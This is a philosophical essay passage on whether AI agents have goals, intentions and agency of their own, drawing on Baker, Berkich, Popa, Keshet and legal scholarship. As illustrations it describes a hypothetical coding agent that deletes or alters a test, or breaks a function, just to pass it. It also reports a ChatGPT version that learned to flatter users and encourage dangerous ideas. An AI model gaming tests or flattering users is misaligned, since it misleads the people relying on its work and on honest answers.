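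To identify the agent's goal, researchers would need a case in which passing the test and writing a correct function require different actions. Suppose the test mistakenly expects 1 March as the day after 28 February 2024, when the right answer is 29 February. An agent that wants only to pass the test will make the function wrong, while one that wants correct dates will question the test. The agent's choice would be behavioural evidence of its goal, although it might also make the function wrong because it believed the test. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they found an internal state that differed between the two kinds of run, and swapping it made the agent question the test instead of making the function wrong. If the same swap worked in other projects, where the two goals required quite different edits, it would be hard to explain the state as anything but a goal.

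## Whether an agent's goals must be its own

Even if researchers found a state that worked as a coding agent's goal, a critic could say that the goal belonged to someone else. The programmer asked for a passing test, and developers trained the model to do what users ask. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that agency requires an intention of one's own and that AI systems have no meaningful agency because their "intentions" come from outside.

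The objection that a system's goals are not its own differs from the objection that its content is derived. When a commander orders a soldier to hold a bridge, the soldier's goal comes from the commander, but the meaning of his thoughts about the bridge does not. A goal can therefore come from someone else and still have original content. Whether a system owns its goals is also a separate question from whether its states are propositional attitudes or conscious, though some arguments against machine agency reintroduce these requirements.

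### Three ways to own a goal

A goal might be a system's own because nobody else caused the system to have it, because the system's organisation produced it, or because the system endorses it. We can test each idea on the soldier, a child whose parents taught her to want to play the piano, and the coding agent that a programmer told to make a test pass.

Suppose a soldier is ordered to block a road, a child's parents praise her for practising the piano until she wants to practise, and a programmer types an instruction for an artificial agent. If owning a goal means that nobody else caused it, the soldier, the child and the artificial agent don't own their goals. But the soldier acts when he blocks the road, and the child acts when she sits down at the piano. People get most of their goals from parents, teachers and employers, so if agency required owning one's goals in this sense, almost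 nobody would be able to act. Dennett's robot, built to protect a sleeper for centuries, wouldn't count as an agent either, however inventive its plans became.

Whether a goal counts as the product of a system's own organisation depends on how much that organisation must contribute. Barandiaran and colleagues tie an agent's norms to what sustains it. By that standard, the soldier's goal of holding the bridge may not be his own, because pursuing it may get him killed. A weaker condition is that the system's own states turn an outside influence into a goal and keep it in place. The soldier meets this condition because he adopts the order out of loyalty or fear, and a different soldier might have deserted. The child may meet it too, if she goes on practising after the praise stops because she has come to enjoy it.

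The coding agent meets the weaker condition to some extent. Its training disposes it to take up the programmer's request, and the goal can then guide it for dozens of steps without another instruction. But the goal may last only as long as the task, and the agent probably has few other goals that could compete with it. There is some competition, because developers train models to refuse some requests. The agent meets the condition to a lesser degree than the soldier does.

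Endorsement is too demanding a condition for acting. A conscript may think the war is wrong and hold the bridge only because the army shoots deserters, but he still acts when he fires. A small child can play the piano before she can consider whether it is worth her time. The coding agent may write that passing tests is worthwhile, but a model could produce that sentence whatever its goals were. For reflective endorsement of the kind Dung describes, the agent would have to be able to reject the goal after considering it. Endorsement matters to responsibility, since we may blame a conscript less than a volunteer, but both of them act.

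*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) bases autonomy on who retains authority over the pursuit of a goal, regardless of where the goal came from. A programmer who can stop the coding agent or change its instructions has only delegated a task to it. An agent whose owner gave it all its goals would still be autonomous if the owner kept no authority over how it pursued them. By this test, the soldier is a delegated agent as long as his commander can recall him. Delegated agents are still agents, so the programmer's authority is no reason to deny that the coding agent acts.

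### Popa on goals that people set

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa (2021) allows that an AI system can be an agent but argues that its goals belong to people. Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and responds by advising the user to seek help. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. Popa argues that this caution makes sense because the designers want people to seek help, and that the program's workings alone cannot explain why it makes sense.

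The program may also set goals for itself, but Popa regards these as sub-goals that serve the designers' purpose. Animals are different, because nobody designed them to survive and reproduce. Popa adopts Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency, but on the looser reading, which lets a system follow norms that others set. An AI system can then be a minimal agent, but Popa thinks it lacks the more advanced agency of human adults, who pursue goals of their own.

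Popa's main concern is responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because their makers can neither foresee nor control everything the machines learn to do. If a Mars rover learns its own way of exploring and falls into a hole, then on Matthias's argument we cannot trace the fall to the designers. Popa replies that the fall defeats their goal of exploring the planet, so it reveals a fault that they should correct. In another example, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. The robot may be doing what its designers intended, which was to entertain, but it breaks another human norm, that toys should be safe.

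In both examples, people's goals provide a standard for judging what the machine did, but they need not be the goals that guide it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how a version of ChatGPT learned that positive responses brought rewards and began to flatter its users, encouraging some of them in dangerous ideas. If flattery became a goal of that model, it was not borrowed from the developers, who had no such goal. Popa could fairly call the flattery a failure to carry out the developers' real goal, but that would not explain why the model failed in this way rather than another.

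*How to Count AIs* concludes that AI agents already promote goals of their own. This is true if a goal is an agent's own whenever nobody else has it, but an agent could have such a goal without endorsing it or being able to question it. The example shows that designers may fail to give agents the goals they intend.

Sub-goals cause a similar disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who attributes harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals." Another considers a system that writes itself a checklist for a task people gave it, such as converting a database to another language. This expert says of a subtask on the list, "That's still an AI goal." We would say the same of an employee. If her manager asks for cheaper supplies and she decides to call a rival supplier, the call is her action,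 though it serves the manager's goal. Likewise, the programmer wanted a passing test, but she may never have thought of looking for where the code sets the length of February.

Popa's argument is a good reason to hold designers and the institutions that approve their systems responsible. It is not an argument that AI systems do not act, and she does not present it as one.

### Baker on intending and saying "I"

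Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued against machine agency directly.

1. To be an agent, something must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have a first-person perspective that we cannot reduce to a third-person one.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. Therefore machines are not agents.

For the sake of argument, Baker grants that a computer can have internal states with propositional content, but she objects that it cannot have the right kind of thought about itself. Her example is J. Johnson, a New York millionaire who is kidnapped, loses his memory and ends up working on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads about the missing millionaire and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, without believing that he himself is. Later he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed, so he believes that he is wealthy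 and that J. Johnson is not. Since he can believe that one is wealthy without believing that the other is, thinking of oneself as "I" is not the same as thinking of someone who happens to be oneself.

Baker takes her account of intention from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to have and endorse a thought such as "I shall go home." The person must think of themselves as "I" in that thought. If Johnson thought only that J. Johnson would go to New York, he would not intend to go anywhere.

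This holds even when someone seems to intend another person's action. Baker says that if Jake intends for Dan to go home, Jake intends to do something himself that will lead Dan to go, such as telling him to. By the same reasoning, the programmer intended to give an instruction that would lead to a repaired function. If the coding agent has no intentions, nobody may have intended the particular four-line edit.

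Baker gives two main reasons for thinking that machines lack the first-person perspective. One is that programs follow rules, and no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "I am that person". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads, and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. Her other reason is that a computer could make a kind of mistake about itself that a person cannot. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may really be having a mild heart attack, but she cannot be wrong about whose pain it is. A computer might answer correctly when people ask about it by name, but describe a different computer whenever it used the word "I".

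Baker concludes that a computer can never have a will of its own. She means not only that people set its goals but also that it could not turn those goals into intentions.

### Berkich's reply to each premise

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) accepts for the sake of argument Baker's premise that agents need intentions. But he points out that Baker wants to show that machines cannot act, so her third premise must say that they necessarily lack a first-person perspective, not just that they lack one now.

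Berkich objects mainly to the second premise. On Davidson's account, a person acts with an intention if a pro attitude and a belief cause her action in the right way. These conditions don't include any thought about "I". Baker could answer that the belief must still be about the agent, since Smith has to believe that she herself will turn on the light by flipping the switch. Berkich replies that an agent can have a belief about itself without thinking of itself as "I". The agent needs only some way of representing itself, which might not involve self-consciousness.

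He adds that the first-person requirement would make intending too slow. Thog the caveman has to climb a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger, and he might die if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree." This objection is less convincing. Baker says that intentions need not be in words and treats intending as a disposition, so Thog could have the required thought without rehearsing it.

Baker's own later work gives Berkich better support. In 2013 she described a dog that wants a bone, remembers where it buried the bone and digs there. The dog reasons from its own point of view but needs no concept of itself. Baker called this a rudimentary first-person perspective, as distinct from the robust one that people have. She associated the rudimentary kind with minimal agency, which infants and many animals have. A coding agent may need no more than this to act, because its commands go to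 its own editor without it having to work out which system it is.

Berkich objects to the third premise, saying that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that can only follow the route fixed by notches someone cut in a plastic disk. But modern machines sense their surroundings, learn by trial and error, and run programs that evolved or that other programs wrote. They can therefore use information that no programmer supplied.

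However, this does not close the gap that Baker described, because more information about a system is still third-person information. A better reply is that people do not acquire a robust first-person perspective by following a rule either. Children somehow develop one, and as Berkich observes, Baker does not explain how. If people can acquire this perspective without inferring it from other facts, the lack of a rule for inferring it does not show that a machine could never acquire it.

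Berkich's best example of machines with borrowed goals is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their routes by comparing slopes and obstacles. He calls this forming intentions of the crudest sort, and he admits that further argument is needed to show that machines can have propositional attitudes at all. The example does weaken the objection from borrowed goals, because the rovers chose how to reach the destinations they were given.

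### Acting on someone's behalf

People can accept that machines act and still think that their agency depends on ours. Wong reports that Ågerfalk's *Artificial intelligence as digital agency* (2020) describes such agency as the "capability of machines to act autonomously, but on behalf of humans, organisations and institutions". Wong compares this with Searle's claim that AI has only derived intentionality. He replies that even if artificial agency is parasitic on human agency, artificial agents still act, so we need to explain what their agency is.

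The reply answers Ågerfalk, who says that the machines act. It would not persuade someone who thinks that only the person acts and the machine is her instrument. A lawyer who signs a contract for a client and the pen she signs with both serve the client's purpose, but only the lawyer acts, so serving another's purpose cannot distinguish agents from instruments. The lawyer understands the contract and could refuse to sign it, whereas the pen has no states that guide what it does. The coding agent is somewhere between the lawyer and the pen in this respect.

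### Keshet on sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have original intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
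4. Systems based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, lack both original intentionality and the ability to take actions as their own.
5. Therefore these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

When a person intends to keep a promise, she understands that she is committed to it. She can later recognise that she broke it, and accept or disown it as hers. Someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has expressed no commitment, and we do not usually blame him. Keshet thinks a model's outputs differ from both cases, because people can judge them right or wrong but the model is not committed to them. For example, it may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two.

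Keshet's title refers to the random draw that usually picks each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a repair, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a command that edits the function and 0.2 to one that deletes the test. Over 100 runs from that point, the agent would delete the test about 20 times, and nothing about the project would explain why it did so in those runs and not in the others. Keshet is right that this variation is not free choice, since randomness does not make an outcome anyone's own doing.

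But the draw is only the last step. Something in the model made the edit four times as probable as the deletion, and this might have been a representation of what the test was for. If the program always took the most probable token, there would be no random draw, but we could still ask why that token was the most probable. A person who tosses a coin to decide between two routes home leaves the route to chance, but she still chose to go home. Keshet's point about sampling is therefore a reply to people who take variety as a sign of free will, but it does not show that nothing in the model amounts to choosing.

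Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Keshet supports it with Searle's argument about syntax and the worry that text alone cannot connect words with things. He also says there is no mechanism by which a model's meanings could become its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière have proposed one, in which training gives internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Keshet also says training does not use sampling. That is true of learning to predict existing text, but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts it has sampled.

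### The functionalist and compatibilist replies

Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it a belief or a commitment, so a machine whose states played the right role would have commitments. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because they usually also care about what happens between input and output, so Block's lookup table would not satisfy them either.

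The functionalist still has to show that something in the model plays the role of a commitment, which for Bratman is to hold an agent to its plan. If a coding agent commits at step 5 to leaving the tests unchanged, it should still leave them unchanged at step 40, even when changing one would be the quickest way to finish.

Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if its causes determine it, as long as those causes include a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this view of free will but says that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, so the model does not respond to reasons. However, a process that training built out of statistical patterns might still respond to reasons. To check, we could tell the coding agent that the test expects the wrong date and see whether it stops trying to pass the test. To count as responsive to reasons, the agent would also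 have to respond sensibly to many other reasons, including some that its training did not cover.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* objects that AI systems behave deterministically, while Keshet stresses that their outputs vary by chance. A compatibilist can say that neither would rule out agency, because agency depends on how the system would have behaved if its reasons had been different.

### Acting and being responsible

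Keshet's first premise and his conclusion are about moral responsibility, and his second premise is about the kind of agency that responsibility requires. He doesn't claim in any of them that every action requires a commitment. A toddler who throws a cup acts, although nobody holds her morally responsible. A coding agent could therefore act, by repairing a function or wrongly deleting a test, without being a suitable target for blame. Keshet sometimes goes further and denies that models have genuine agency. To show that, he would need to add that agency requires commitment, which would mean that the toddler has no agency either.

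Popa's conclusion that only people are responsible is also compatible with machines acting. But Baker's premises are about agency itself, so if they are true, the coding agent does not act.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) further separates the capacity to do wrong from responsibility for it. Semler argues that some agents can do wrong without being responsible, and that neither these agents nor responsible ones need to be conscious. Semler nevertheless denies that existing AI systems are agents, because they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. This objection depends on evidence about the systems' internal states, not on who set their goals. Some of the most relevant experiments, such as those that swapped concepts inside Claude models, came after Semler's paper.

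### Companies, courts and legal intent

List has compared AI systems with group agents such as companies, which are also nonhuman candidates for agency. A company's founders give it its purpose, its shareholders can change that purpose, and it acts only through people. We still say that the company decided to close a factory, even if no single employee wanted to close it. If companies are agents, then something can be an agent even when other people set its goals.

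The comparison is less helpful on whether an agent needs a mind. A company consists partly of people who have beliefs and intentions, so a critic can say that it gets its agency from them. The coding agent contains no such people, but companies may not always contain them either. According to *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), the law of several US states allows an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

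Gervais and Nay argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility rather than to describe what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. US statutes also recognise contracts that software forms without anyone reviewing them, and the decision to use the software for such transactions supplies the intent. In criminal cases, courts usually infer intent from the circumstances, and they convict companies even though companies have no minds.

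Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. They reject the view that a system without a mind cannot have legally relevant intent, and they oppose making AI systems legal persons. They do not claim that these systems have consciousness, moral agency or subjective experience.

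This is a reasonable way to assign liability, but it cannot establish whether a machine really intends anything. The court could enforce the sale of the farm even if the owner had privately meant it as a joke, so someone can have legal intent without the corresponding mental state. Someone can also have the mental state without the legal intent, since a child below the age of criminal responsibility may fully intend to steal a bicycle. If a court held a company liable because its coding agent had intentionally deleted a test, the judgment would settle who had to pay without establishing that any state inside the agent represented deleting the test as a way of making the remaining tests pass.

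Gervais and Nay ran experiments to see whether AI agents keep pursuing an objective through a series of failures and devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Such persistence is behavioural evidence of a goal, whether the goal came from the agent or from the person who gave it the task.
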